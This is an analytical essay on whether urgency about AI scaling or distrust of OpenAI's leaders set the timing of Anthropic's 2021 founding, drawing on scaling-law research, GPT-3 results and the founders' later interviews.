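# Whether urgency about scaling drove the timing of Anthropic's 2021 founding

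## What happened, and what exactly is in dispute?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that trains large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text, and sells access to them under the name Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. It has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world. According to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), its stock market flotation in November 2026 left each founder with shares worth more than $20 billion. The founders are building advanced AI while warning that it could do catastrophic harm.

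Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, is usually said to have left OpenAI because of disagreements over how to develop AI safely. That is true, but it doesn't explain why he left in December 2020, since he had worked there for four and a half years and had disagreed with its other leaders for much of that time. He and his colleagues may have left then because they thought AI was advancing too fast to wait, because they had stopped trusting the people who ran OpenAI, or for both reasons.

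### OpenAI in 2020

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, to raise money for scaling, which means making a model more capable by training a larger network on more data with more computing power. OpenAI (2019) explained that it had decided to "scale much faster than we'd planned" and would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years.

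Investors and employees in the new "capped-profit" company could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake, 100 times for the first investors. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a share of the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Three of the eight directors in March 2019 were also OpenAI's leading executives: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

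Microsoft invested $1 billion in the for-profit arm that same year, as Entrepreneur's *‘Our Mission Remains the Same’* records. So the OpenAI of 2020 was a nonprofit in control of a business that depended on a large technology company for much of its money. (OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit, in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit still controls it.)

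### The seven founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, counts seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, names the other five as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

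Dario Amodei, who has a doctorate in biophysics, was OpenAI's vice president of research. He led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known, and set its research direction with Sutskever. Daniela Amodei joined from the payments company Stripe. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin write in a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that she managed engineers, recruited staff and co-led the early language-model project. She was married to Holden Karnofsky, a member of OpenAI's board. When she left, she was vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

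Kaplan, a physics professor, led research on scaling laws, measured patterns that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. McCandlish, another physicist, worked on them with him. Brown led the engineering of GPT-3. Olah ran an interpretability team, which tried to work out what goes on inside neural networks. Clark, a former journalist, was the policy director. Together, the seven had much of the know-how behind GPT-3, which made it possible for them to build a rival.

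### Chronology

Kevin Roose of *The Atlantic*, who interviewed more than 150 people, provides the fullest reporting on the day of the resignations. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙玥 (Long Yue), summarises it in Chinese. The following sequence combines Roose's reporting with Hagey and Jin's reconstruction and the two companies' announcements.

- Mid-2016: Dario Amodei leaves Google for OpenAI, having turned down a place on its founding team the year before.
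- February 2018: Elon Musk, until then OpenAI's main financial supporter, leaves its board.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates the capped-profit company. Microsoft invests $1 billion in the course of the year.
- November 2019: Altman writes to the board about Amodei's promotion to vice president of research.
- May 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3. Soon afterward it launches its first commercial product, a service through which outside developers can use its models.
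- Late 2020: a group forms around Amodei with the aim of starting a company, and Daniela Amodei leads the exit negotiations.
- December 2020: Amodei tells an all-staff video meeting that he and six colleagues are resigning.
- 29 December 2020: OpenAI announces Amodei's departure to the public.
- 28 May 2021: Anthropic announces that it has raised $124 million.

The last of these was a Series A, a start-up's first large round of investment, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the founders of Facebook, also invested, as did James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, who had once run Google. The sum was about six and a half times the average Series A, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup*, but only about an eighth of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI two years earlier. Anthropic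 (2021) said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems" that people could steer and interpret, and that it expected to focus on research for the time being.

### How many people left, and when

Published counts range from seven people to about fourteen. The S-1 refers to seven co-founders, and Rajiv Singh's *Anthropic*, a profile in the Indian magazine *Open*, likewise describes Amodei and six colleagues celebrating their last day at OpenAI on a video call. Hagey and Jin write that the Amodeis left with "nearly a dozen other employees". AI Business counted eleven people, the siblings and at least nine more. In June 2021, Tech Brew reported around twelve people besides the siblings, or about fourteen in total.

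These figures are compatible if the founders are counted separately from the colleagues who followed them. Seven people resigned together. Long Yue reports that the exit terms let them recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, in return for a promise not to do so for the following year. A forum thread from that winter, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, shows the effect. Commenters compiled a list of leavers from Twitter posts and LinkedIn profiles, and dated Daniela Amodei's departure to December, Nicholas Joseph's to January and Amanda Askell's to February. Their list contains ten people who went to Anthropic. Kaplan, whom they missed, brings the total to eleven, which matches AI Business's figure, and two or three later arrivals would bring it to Tech Brew's fourteen. Not everyone who left OpenAI in those months belonged to the group. The thread also mentions Jacob Jackson, who left to work on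 his own project.

The dates vary for a similar reason. The seven resigned at a staff meeting in December 2020, but outsiders learned of it from OpenAI's notice of 29 December (OpenAI, 2020), which named only Amodei and referred to "a handful" of colleagues. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $450M to build powerful but trustworthy AI systems* (2023) puts the launch in 2020, when the group came together. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives May 2021, when the company announced itself. Anthropic dates its own founding to "the beginning of 2021", which is the most sensible date to use. An earlier date matters more for the founders' motives, because they must have decided to leave at some point in 2020, before they hired lawyers to negotiate their exit.

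### Three decisions

Anthropic's founding involved three decisions: to leave OpenAI, to build large models, and to do so in 2020–21. A good reason for one may not be a reason for the others.

People who distrust their employer can resign without starting a competitor. Long Yue reports that Amodei considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019. So a complete loss of faith in Altman would explain the resignations, but not why the group went on to train its own models. Its members could have taken university posts, advised governments, or studied the safety of other companies' models. They chose to work at large scale, which was expensive and risked pushing other companies to move faster.

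The timing also needs its own explanation. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei had considered quitting as early as 2017 over a proposal to sell AGI to governments. Whatever moved the founders in 2020 must therefore have been absent or weaker in 2017 and 2019. A conviction Amodei had held since joining OpenAI might explain why he wanted a safer laboratory, but not, by itself, why he founded one that winter.

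### Three meanings of "urgency"

The word "urgency" is also ambiguous. It can mean a belief that dangerous AI is near. It can mean a belief that newcomers will soon be unable to get the money, computing power or staff they need to enter the field. It can also mean deciding too hastily.

Suppose an engineer has to decide when to build a flood wall for a town. She may face a near danger without a closing window or haste, if she expects a flood within five years, has money that will still be there next year, and spends twelve months on the plans. She may face only a closing window, if she expects no serious flood for a century and has had a design ready for two years, but her grant expires on Friday. Or she may only be hasty, if there is no flood in prospect and no deadline, but she signs the contract after a single meeting because she is tired of arguing with the council.

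Each meaning of urgency requires different evidence. What the founders wrote in 2020 about the pace of AI can show whether they thought the danger was near. Whether they thought a window was closing depends on what they expected the next generation of models to cost and how long they thought they could keep a team together. Judging whether they acted in haste requires knowing how long they planned and what alternatives they weighed. Evidence that Anthropic entered a race doesn't show that its founders were rash, and they could have felt pressed for time even if they planned carefully for months.

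### The urgency account and the governance account

On the urgency account, the founders started Anthropic when they did because they believed that dangerous AI was approaching fast, or that their chance to compete was closing. There is a good case for this account. Several of the seven had measured how predictably models improve with scale, and GPT-3 had just shown the public what a large model could do. They resigned about seven months after its release. Those results gave them reason to expect much more powerful systems, each costing more than the last, and so to start a separate laboratory while a newcomer could still afford it. The founders went straight on to build large-scale systems, which is consistent with this account. But Amodei had believed in scaling for years. Long Yue describes a 26-page internal paper from 2017 in which Amodei already argued that machine intelligence is essentially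 a function of scale. Anyone defending the urgency account therefore has to show that something changed in 2020, either in the founders' forecasts or in what they stood to lose by waiting.

On the governance account, the timing resulted from a dispute over who controlled OpenAI, how it made decisions and whether its leaders could be trusted. Hagey and Jin, who spoke to current and former employees of both companies, write that the reasons for the break included "power and credit" as well as safety. They report that when Altman asked Amodei to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Neither point concerns how soon AGI might arrive. OpenAI's friendly notice of 29 December, which mentioned a shared goal, is weak evidence against this account because both sides had agreed not to disparage each other in public. But a quarrel explains why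 someone would resign much better than why they would start a company with costly plans for computing, and this quarrel, too, had been going on for years.

The two accounts are compatible, and some of the evidence supports both. According to Long Yue, one of Amodei's conditions for staying was that OpenAI's safety staff should have a veto over new products. This demand concerns who makes decisions, but only somebody who expected the products to become dangerous would think it worth making. Karen Hao also connects the two accounts in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. She writes that the founders disagreed fundamentally with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility that AI might devastate civilization, and that Amodei judged Altman's conduct in that light. A lack of candour that might be tolerable in the head of an ordinary software company is much more serious in somebody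 who may soon control a dangerous technology.

Each account may also be right about a different decision, with distrust driving the founders out of OpenAI and their expectations about scaling leading them to build large models once they were out. The accounts conflict mainly over the timing. If the seven would have stayed to build GPT-4 had they trusted Altman and Brockman but held the same views about the pace of AI, then urgency alone did not set the date. If they would still have resigned that December had they distrusted both men just as much but thought AGI was fifty years away, then the governance account is right about the departure, though it would not explain why they then raised $124 million to train large models.

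## What did the founders believe in 2020 about how fast AI would advance?

The urgency account depends on the belief that AI models improve in a regular way as developers scale them up. Several of Anthropic's founders believed this before most of their field did. They published measurements of the pattern in January 2020, and by May they had tested it on GPT-3. It is harder to establish when they expected dangerous AI to arrive, because the scaling laws they measured do not include time as a variable.

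### The 2017 memo

Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023) that he formed his view gradually between 2014 and 2017. In his first job in AI, at the Chinese search company Baidu, he had to build the best speech recognition system he could. He made simple changes, such as adding layers or training the network longer, and saw very consistent patterns in the results. At first he assumed the patterns were specific to speech, but then he saw them in robotics and in programs that played the video game Dota. Sutskever, whom he met shortly before OpenAI began, had come to a similar view and told him that the models "just want to learn".

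Amodei set out the idea in a 2017 memo, "The Big Blob of Compute". In a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei* (2026), he summarised its claim that clever new techniques matter very little and about seven other things matter a great deal. The first five are plenty of computing power, plenty of data, good data that covers a wide range, long enough training, and a training goal that stays useful at any scale, such as predicting the next word of a text. The last two are technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. Amodei remembers that GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, had just come out when he wrote the memo. OpenAI did not publish GPT-1 until June 2018, so he probably means an internal version.

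In this summary, the memo covers what makes AI improve but doesn't forecast when it would reach any particular level. Amodei was already worried about the consequences. The Information's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026) describes a November 2017 talk in Washington where he told national security specialists he feared that new AI systems would act too fast for people "to supervise, give the go-ahead to, or maybe even understand".

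He was not certain that scaling would lead to human-level AI. He told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, "this was a 50/50 thing", though he thought it much more likely than other people did. He said this after scaling had succeeded, when people tend to remember having been surer than they were, so his admission of doubt is probably reliable.

### The scaling-laws paper

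*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) quantified the claim. Four of its ten authors later co-founded Anthropic: Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the research; Amodei, who advised throughout; and Brown. Two more founders, Clark and Olah, appear in the acknowledgements.

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Researchers score it by its loss, which is the average of −log p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero, but no model can achieve this because human writing is never fully predictable.

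The team trained many models, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. They also varied the shape of the networks and found that it hardly mattered as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. Changing one measure of shape by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

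The loss depended strongly on model size, data and computing power. Each relationship was a power law, meaning that multiplying the quantity by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. In the table, N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the computing power used in training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

| Quantity | Fitted law for the loss | Effect of doubling | Effect of a tenfold increase |
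|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower |
| Data | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Computing power | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

Each law holds only if the other ingredients are plentiful. The last figure in the table comes from 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which means that 89% of the loss remains after a tenfold increase in computing power. Computing power has the smallest exponent because a developer has to divide it between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best use of ten times the computing power was to train a model about five times larger on about twice as much data.

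The law for model size predicts a loss about 30% lower for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, a fall from 2.3 to 1.6 in the paper's units. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many, and 117^−0.076 is 0.70. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 1.6 means about 20%. These figures are idealised, because the law applies to models trained on ample data until they stop improving, and OpenAI did not train GPT-3 that way.

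The same laws can also look discouraging. At an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times (2²⁰) as much computing power. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out these diminishing returns themselves, but the regularity of the results impressed people. The trend in computing power held over eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of flattening at the top. A company could therefore train small models cheaply, draw a line through the results, and estimate the loss of a much more expensive model before paying to train it.

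### Abilities, dates and later corrections

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better, but nobody could calculate from the loss what the model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compared it to economic growth, where the total doesn't show which technologies produced it. Amodei made the same point to Patel in 2023 by comparing it to weather, where averages are predictable but a particular day is not. He said that when he worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the ability to do arithmetic or write code sometimes appeared very abruptly. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) still treats it as an open question how far in advance anyone can predict new abilities. It also stresses that scaling laws are patterns in data, not "inviolable principles".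 Kaplan and colleagues conceded in 2020 that they had no solid theory of why the laws held, and so could not tell when to trust them.

Using the laws to predict dates also requires knowing how fast developers add computing power. Anthropic's later *Core Views on AI Safety* says that some of the founders had noticed in the mid-2010s that the computation going into the largest models was growing tenfold every year. Kaplan gave the same figure in a written statement to the US Senate. Combined with the exponent of 0.05, this growth rate implies that the loss of the best models would fall by about 11% a year and halve in about six years. That was fast, but it was not a forecast of AGI, since nobody knew what loss AGI would correspond to. It also depended on companies and investors multiplying their spending every year, which was not guaranteed.

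Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models and little on more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion, and that the large models of the time had been trained on far too little text. So the founders were wrong in 2020 about how best to scale. But the correction did not weaken the case for urgency, because it meant that developers could get better models from the computing power they already had.

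### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed

Amodei had drawn strong conclusions from GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. Weinberg and colleagues quote him as saying that he "freaked out" about what it might lead to and did not know whether he was "crazy or prescient". OpenAI called the model's reading comprehension "rudimentary". Amodei told Patel about giving a model a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect performing a crude statistical regression, though it had never seen that exact task.

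*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) described GPT-3, a much larger test of the same idea. Five of Anthropic's seven founders were among the authors. The team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. They then gave the models tasks described in ordinary words, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and did no further training for each task.

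The power law for computing power held for another two orders of magnitude, with only small deviations. The abilities also improved with size, and larger models gained more from the examples. On LAMBADA, which requires a model to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, about 18 points above the previous record. Other researchers had recently used this test to argue that enlarging models further was "not the path forward". On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 71.2%, beating systems that researchers had tuned specifically for the task.

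In other respects GPT-3 was still weak. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, it scored 79.3%, against 85.6% for the best specialised system and 95.6% for people. On Natural Questions, a test of precise factual knowledge, it scored 29.9%, against 36.6% for a specialised model. It also struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues had shown that scaling kept working, but also that the largest model in the world did worse than an ordinary adult on many simple tasks.

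GPT-3 also came close to a limit that the founders had estimated themselves. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that two of their scaling laws would eventually contradict each other, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing power and a trillion parameters, and concluded that the laws must fail at or before that point. In January they described it as "many orders of magnitude away". Four months later, GPT-3 had taken about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, by their rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That was within a factor of three of the limit in computing power, and the model was within a factor of six in size. The estimate could have been wrong by a factor of ten either way, but anyone who took it seriously had to allow that the trend might soon change.

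In 2020, Amodei was unsure how much further scaling was the best way forward. He told Patel that GPT-3 seemed to him to have grasped the essence of language. He expected more scaling to work, but wondered whether it would be more efficient to add reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for reaching a goal. Kaplan's views were changing too. In the slides for his talk *Human Level AI by 2030?*, he wrote that his perspective on AI progress had "slowly shifted" since he began working on AI in about 2018. He had been giving versions of the talk since 2019. Around 2021 it was called "Scaling Laws, GPT-3, and Self-Supervision", and he added human-level AI and a year to the title only later. The change of title is weak evidence of what he thought, but it is consistent with his being confident about the trend in 2020 and not yet publicly committed to a date.

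### The reported delay to Microsoft's investment

One report suggests that people around Amodei thought AGI might be very near. According to Weinberg and colleagues, OpenAI's safety team held up Microsoft's $1 billion investment for several months in 2019 because its members worried that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, could be AGI.

If this is accurate, it is the clearest case of a belief about scaling affecting a major decision at OpenAI before the split. The account comes from one unnamed former OpenAI leader who knew about the talks, but who also complained that the safety team "felt like a priesthood" and might well have exaggerated its fears. Long Yue reports that Amodei was fighting over the terms of the same deal, which could also explain a delay. The story is still believable, because someone who gave scaling an even chance of leading to human-level AI, and could not predict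 which abilities the next model would have, might reasonably want to settle who would control it before signing a contract.

The story is awkward evidence for the urgency account, though, because GPT-3 turned out not to be AGI. Anyone who had feared in 2019 that it might be should have been somewhat relieved by the summer of 2020, at least about the immediate future. GPT-3 did support a longer-term worry that later models would keep improving.

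### How a belief in scaling could lead to urgency

The fact that larger models are better does not by itself explain a hurry to found a company in 2020–21, so the argument needs several more steps. The founders stated some of them, usually after the founding, and the rest are inferences.

1. Models will keep improving as developers scale them up. The founders stated this at the time. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better".
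2. Some of the new abilities will come as a surprise, and may be dangerous. The 2020 paper raises the possibility of hidden jumps in ability. Anthropic staff developed the argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), where they wrote that unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate the consequences of releasing a model.
3. Each improvement will cost far more than the last, so newcomers will soon be unable to afford to compete. The first half follows from the exponents. The second half is an inference.
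4. Other companies will see the same evidence and speed up. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* contains this claim, but it dates from 2022. That the founders were already reasoning this way in 2020 is an inference.
5. Scaling will not make models safe, so people have to do the safety work separately, before the models become dangerous. Amodei said in 2023 that his group had held the first part of this belief at OpenAI. *Core Views on AI Safety* adds that many at Anthropic had believed in very rapid progress since the discovery of the scaling laws. That they thought in 2020 that time was running short is a reasonable inference from the two.
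6. The group should therefore leave and start its own laboratory straight away. This is an inference too, and it does not follow from the other five.

There is good evidence for the rising costs in step 3. Brown and colleagues found after training GPT-3 that a bug had left some test questions in its training data, and reported that training cost too much to repeat. They had also needed a computing cluster supplied by Microsoft. In 2023 Amodei agreed with Patel that the leading models cost very roughly $100 million each to train. Anthropic's first investment round, at $124 million, would have paid for about one. A group that wanted to train frontier models without a large company behind it was therefore better off starting in 2021 than in 2023. But the founders may not have thought so. Long Yue reports that a founding document of 2021 put the cost of building AGI at about $10 billion, a sum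 the group had no obvious way to raise in either year.

Step 4 is less straightforward. Every rival now had the formulas from the scaling-laws paper and a demonstration from the GPT-3 paper. Amodei understood the danger of publishing such work. Weinberg and colleagues report that from 2018 he had pressed OpenAI to review research for what it might reveal to adversaries such as China. Outside interest was also growing. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on an October 2020 workshop, records that several participants expected the trend to continue in models much larger than GPT-3. Yet most of the field was still unconvinced. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei described his group as "among the first believers" in almost limitless scaling, an idea much more widely accepted by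 then. The founders therefore had a head start that they would lose if they waited, but they were not yet in much of a race.

The argument from safety work is a better reason to build a large laboratory than to found one early. Amodei told Fortune that adding computing power to a model does not specify its values. He told Patel that researchers must also test safety methods on the most capable models, because some methods only work on them. In one proposed method, two models debate each other in front of a human judge, and weak models could not argue coherently enough for the judge to learn anything. If this is right, a safety laboratory has to be able to build or use frontier models. But Amodei also said that three years earlier, which would be 2020, he had not expected interpretability research to depend so much on capable models. So the founders probably found the case for working at scale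 less convincing in 2020 than their later explanations suggest.

The belief in scaling explains Step 6 less well than any other step. OpenAI already had the staff, the models and Microsoft's computers. If time was short, the founders had a strong reason to stay and use them, since a new company would need months to hire people and buy computing power before it could train anything. Leaving makes sense only if the founders also thought they couldn't do the safety work properly at OpenAI, or couldn't trust its leaders with the results.

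### A belief three years older than the exit

Belief in scaling did not distinguish those who left OpenAI from those who stayed. Sutskever already held a similar view when OpenAI began, and he stayed. By March 2019, the company had decided to raise billions of dollars to scale faster. Amodei told Fortune that his group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that scaling would continue to work and that safety required something more.

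Amodei held the belief by 2017 but did not resign until December 2020, which is also a problem for the urgency account. The best reply is that his belief became much stronger in between. He held it as a hypothesis in 2017 and gave it even odds in 2019, and in 2020 the scaling-law equations, published in January, and GPT-3, released in May, added evidence for it. A person may reasonably stay in a job while only suspecting that something dangerous is coming, and feel differently once there are measurements to support the suspicion.

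This reply makes 2020 a more likely year for the departure than 2017 or 2018, but Amodei has not said his estimate of the time remaining fell sharply that year. He has said he was later surprised by how much further scaling went. The new evidence also gave the founders as good a reason to train GPT-4 at OpenAI as to train a rival model elsewhere.

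## What reasons have the founders given, and have they changed?

Anthropic's founders have explained their departure from OpenAI many times, and their emphasis has shifted. In 2021 and 2022 they talked mostly about a research programme that needed its own organisation. By 2026 Dario Amodei was saying he left because he could not trust the people running OpenAI. The founders have said very little about why they left when they did.

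What the founders wrote around the time of the split deserves more weight than their later recollections, because they did not yet know that scaling would keep working for years, that chatbots would become a huge business, or that Anthropic would become a serious rival to OpenAI.

### Documents from 2020 and 2021

Hagey and Jin describe a long memo about two types of AI company, which Amodei wrote during his last weeks at OpenAI. "Market" companies, such as OpenAI, expected to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

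Hagey and Jin don't report whether the percentages referred to staff, money or general outlook, so it's hard to tell from the memo what kind of business he had in mind. But it does show that he wanted a company that sold something, rather than a charity, as long as selling came second. As they describe it, the memo is about what sort of company should handle AGI, and they mention no forecast of when AGI would arrive.

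OpenAI gave a similar account in its notice of 29 December 2020, reporting that the departing staff had said their project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". It also quoted Amodei's farewell to the staff, in which he thanked Altman and said that people working on safe AGI had a duty to cooperate.

In the same notice, OpenAI announced that Mira Murati, who had led the launch of its first commercial product, would take charge of research, product and partnerships. She argued that using the models carefully in products gave OpenAI experience with deploying them safely. So by the end of 2020, OpenAI was publicly leaning towards learning from products, and the departing group towards doing more research first.

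According to Long Yue's summary of Roose's reporting, Amodei wrote a founding document in 2021 in which he imagined a safety research laboratory of about 50 people, which would have been small for a race to AGI. He estimated that building AGI would cost $10 billion, roughly 80 times what Anthropic raised that May. He may have expected other companies to build AGI while his laboratory studied the risks, or to raise far more money himself later.

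The estimate does suggest that Amodei thought a large technology company could afford to build AGI, since it was only ten times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019. That belief would have given him reason to expect others to try. But the estimate covers only the cost, not how many years of research remained.

Anthropic's May 2021 announcement is the only one of these documents that the founders themselves addressed to the public. Amodei described the goal as research that would produce "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which the company would then deploy for people's benefit. Making models more capable was therefore part of the stated aim from the beginning. The company also promised safety work to make large models more reliable, build tools to interpret them, and bring human feedback into their development and use. It listed GPT-3 and scaling laws among its staff's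 earlier research but did not mention the break with OpenAI.

The funding announcement also did not mention any approaching danger or closing opportunity. Daniela Amodei told Tech Brew that the team would push its research forward for the next few months and hoped to have more to share later in the year. This sounds unhurried, but it is only weak evidence that the founders felt no urgency, because start-ups seldom discuss their worries when they announce their first investment.

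On the same day, Waters and Kruppa (2021) gave another explanation in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, a *Financial Times* article. Citing two unnamed people familiar with the split, they traced it to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak quotes the passage in *Anthropic AI*, a page of his notes. Amodei later denied a version of this explanation.

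### The first long explanations, 2022–23

The siblings gave their first long account in March 2022, in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. When the host asked what they had intended in forming the company, Daniela Amodei said they had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed about AI research and safety. Dario Amodei described the bet as "scaling plus safety". He said they had been trying to make it inside OpenAI and eventually concluded that it would be better to have an organisation devoted entirely to it.

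Neither of them criticised anybody, but Dario Amodei added that such an organisation could make all its strategic decisions with the bet in mind. This is a politely worded reason about governance. He and his colleagues could already research scaling and safety at OpenAI, but they did not have the final say over the company's strategy.

Dario Amodei compared large models to a computing cluster or an office, something a laboratory needs before it can do the work it cares about. He said a newly trained model is "blank" and probably does not do what people want, and that the important part is what researchers then do with it. His sister, Daniela Amodei, said that models of different sizes have different safety problems. A small model asked the same question several times may become incoherent, while a larger one may keep defending a false answer so plausibly that the user believes it.

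In the interview, Dario Amodei also came closest to explaining the timing. He said that some existing models already shared properties with the dangerous systems people worried about, such as being open-ended and hard to predict. He thought this had become true only in the previous couple of years, and perhaps had not been true five years earlier. On this view, GPT-3 and other models of its time had given safety researchers something to experiment on. That would make 2020 a better year than 2016 to start a safety laboratory, but no better than 2022.

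He did not sound as if he thought AGI was imminent. He called the case for existential risk "an argument with many steps" that seemed at least potentially legitimate in the long term, and he doubted there was much value in discussing it a lot at that point. He also thought developers were unlikely to reach AGI just by enlarging language models, though he expected scaling to be a central ingredient. He may have been understating his views, since he said in the same conversation that Anthropic should not stir up excitement about giant models. But this audience was already worried about AGI and would not have been shocked to hear that he thought it was close.

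The founders' explanation closest to the urgency account came a year later and centred on the speed of progress. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that its founders had started the company because AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, and they were not confident that this would go well. It added that the impact might begin soon, "perhaps in the coming decade".

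Anthropic's 2023 essay is only limited evidence that urgency about scaling drove the timing. Anthropic recalled that in 2019 several obstacles still seemed capable of slowing or stopping progress, including logical reasoning, long-term memory and the ability to handle images as well as text. Some had since been overcome, and most of the staff had become "increasingly convinced" that rapid progress would continue. The founders therefore had better reason to expect this in 2023 than when they left OpenAI. Anthropic also wrote that it did not consider the systems of 2023 an imminent concern, even though they were more powerful than GPT-3.

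Amodei first publicly cited trust as a reason in July 2023, when Fortune asked him why he had left. Besides the group's beliefs about scaling and safety, he mentioned that its members "really trusted each other and wanted to work together", but he did not name anyone they distrusted.

### From vision to distrust, 2024–26

Amodei said more in November 2024, when he rejected two common explanations for leaving OpenAI (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said that he and his colleagues did not leave because they disliked the deal with Microsoft, and that they had not objected to commercialisation. They had built GPT-3, he said, and he had helped commercialise it. He acknowledged that there had been a lot of argument about how to do the deal.

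His denial fits the 2020 memo, since someone who wanted a company to be 25% market is unlikely to have opposed selling products. It fits less well with Long Yue's report that Amodei resented OpenAI's commercialisation as a betrayal of its original promise to work free of the need for financial returns. The denial also doesn't rule out the disagreements that Waters and Kruppa's sources described, which were over OpenAI's direction after the investment. He could have accepted the investment and still disliked what the company did next.

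The reason he did give was a difference of "vision". He wanted a cautious, honest way of bringing powerful AI into the world, with safety as more than something a company talks about because "it helps with recruiting". He said people with such a vision should go off with others they trust and carry it out, because arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive. He raised dishonesty only hypothetically: "You might think they're dishonest. Who knows?" He called questions about who trusts whom "profoundly uninteresting".

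Daniela Amodei used similar words that autumn when she told Lightspeed, an investment firm, that the seven founders had shared a strong vision for developing transformative AI. In the founders' filmed conversation of December 2024, transcribed in heuristi.ca's *Building Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan jokes that he went into AI because he was bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Another founder, evidently Dario Amodei, recalls showing Kaplan results from AI models until he agreed that they were very general. A summary of the same film, sozai.app's *Building Anthropic*, attributes the company's founding to the founders' long collaboration and shared vision. Though lighthearted, the conversation supports what the siblings had said in 2022, that the group had worked together for years before it became a company.

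By July 2025 Amodei was no longer speaking hypothetically. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), that he started a company because those he had worked for were not really run to benefit the world. He said one of them often used a story about its mission in recruiting, and that over the years he had come to see that the story "was not sincere". Kantrowitz pointed out that this had to be OpenAI. He asked whether Amodei, who had led GPT-3 and whose project had for a time used half of OpenAI's computing power, would not have been in the best position to make the models safe if he had stayed.

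Amodei replied that training a model does not give you control over when the company releases it, how the company is governed, whom it employs or what it tells the public. If the company's leader is dishonest, Amodei said, "You're just contributing to something bad," no matter how good your technical work is.

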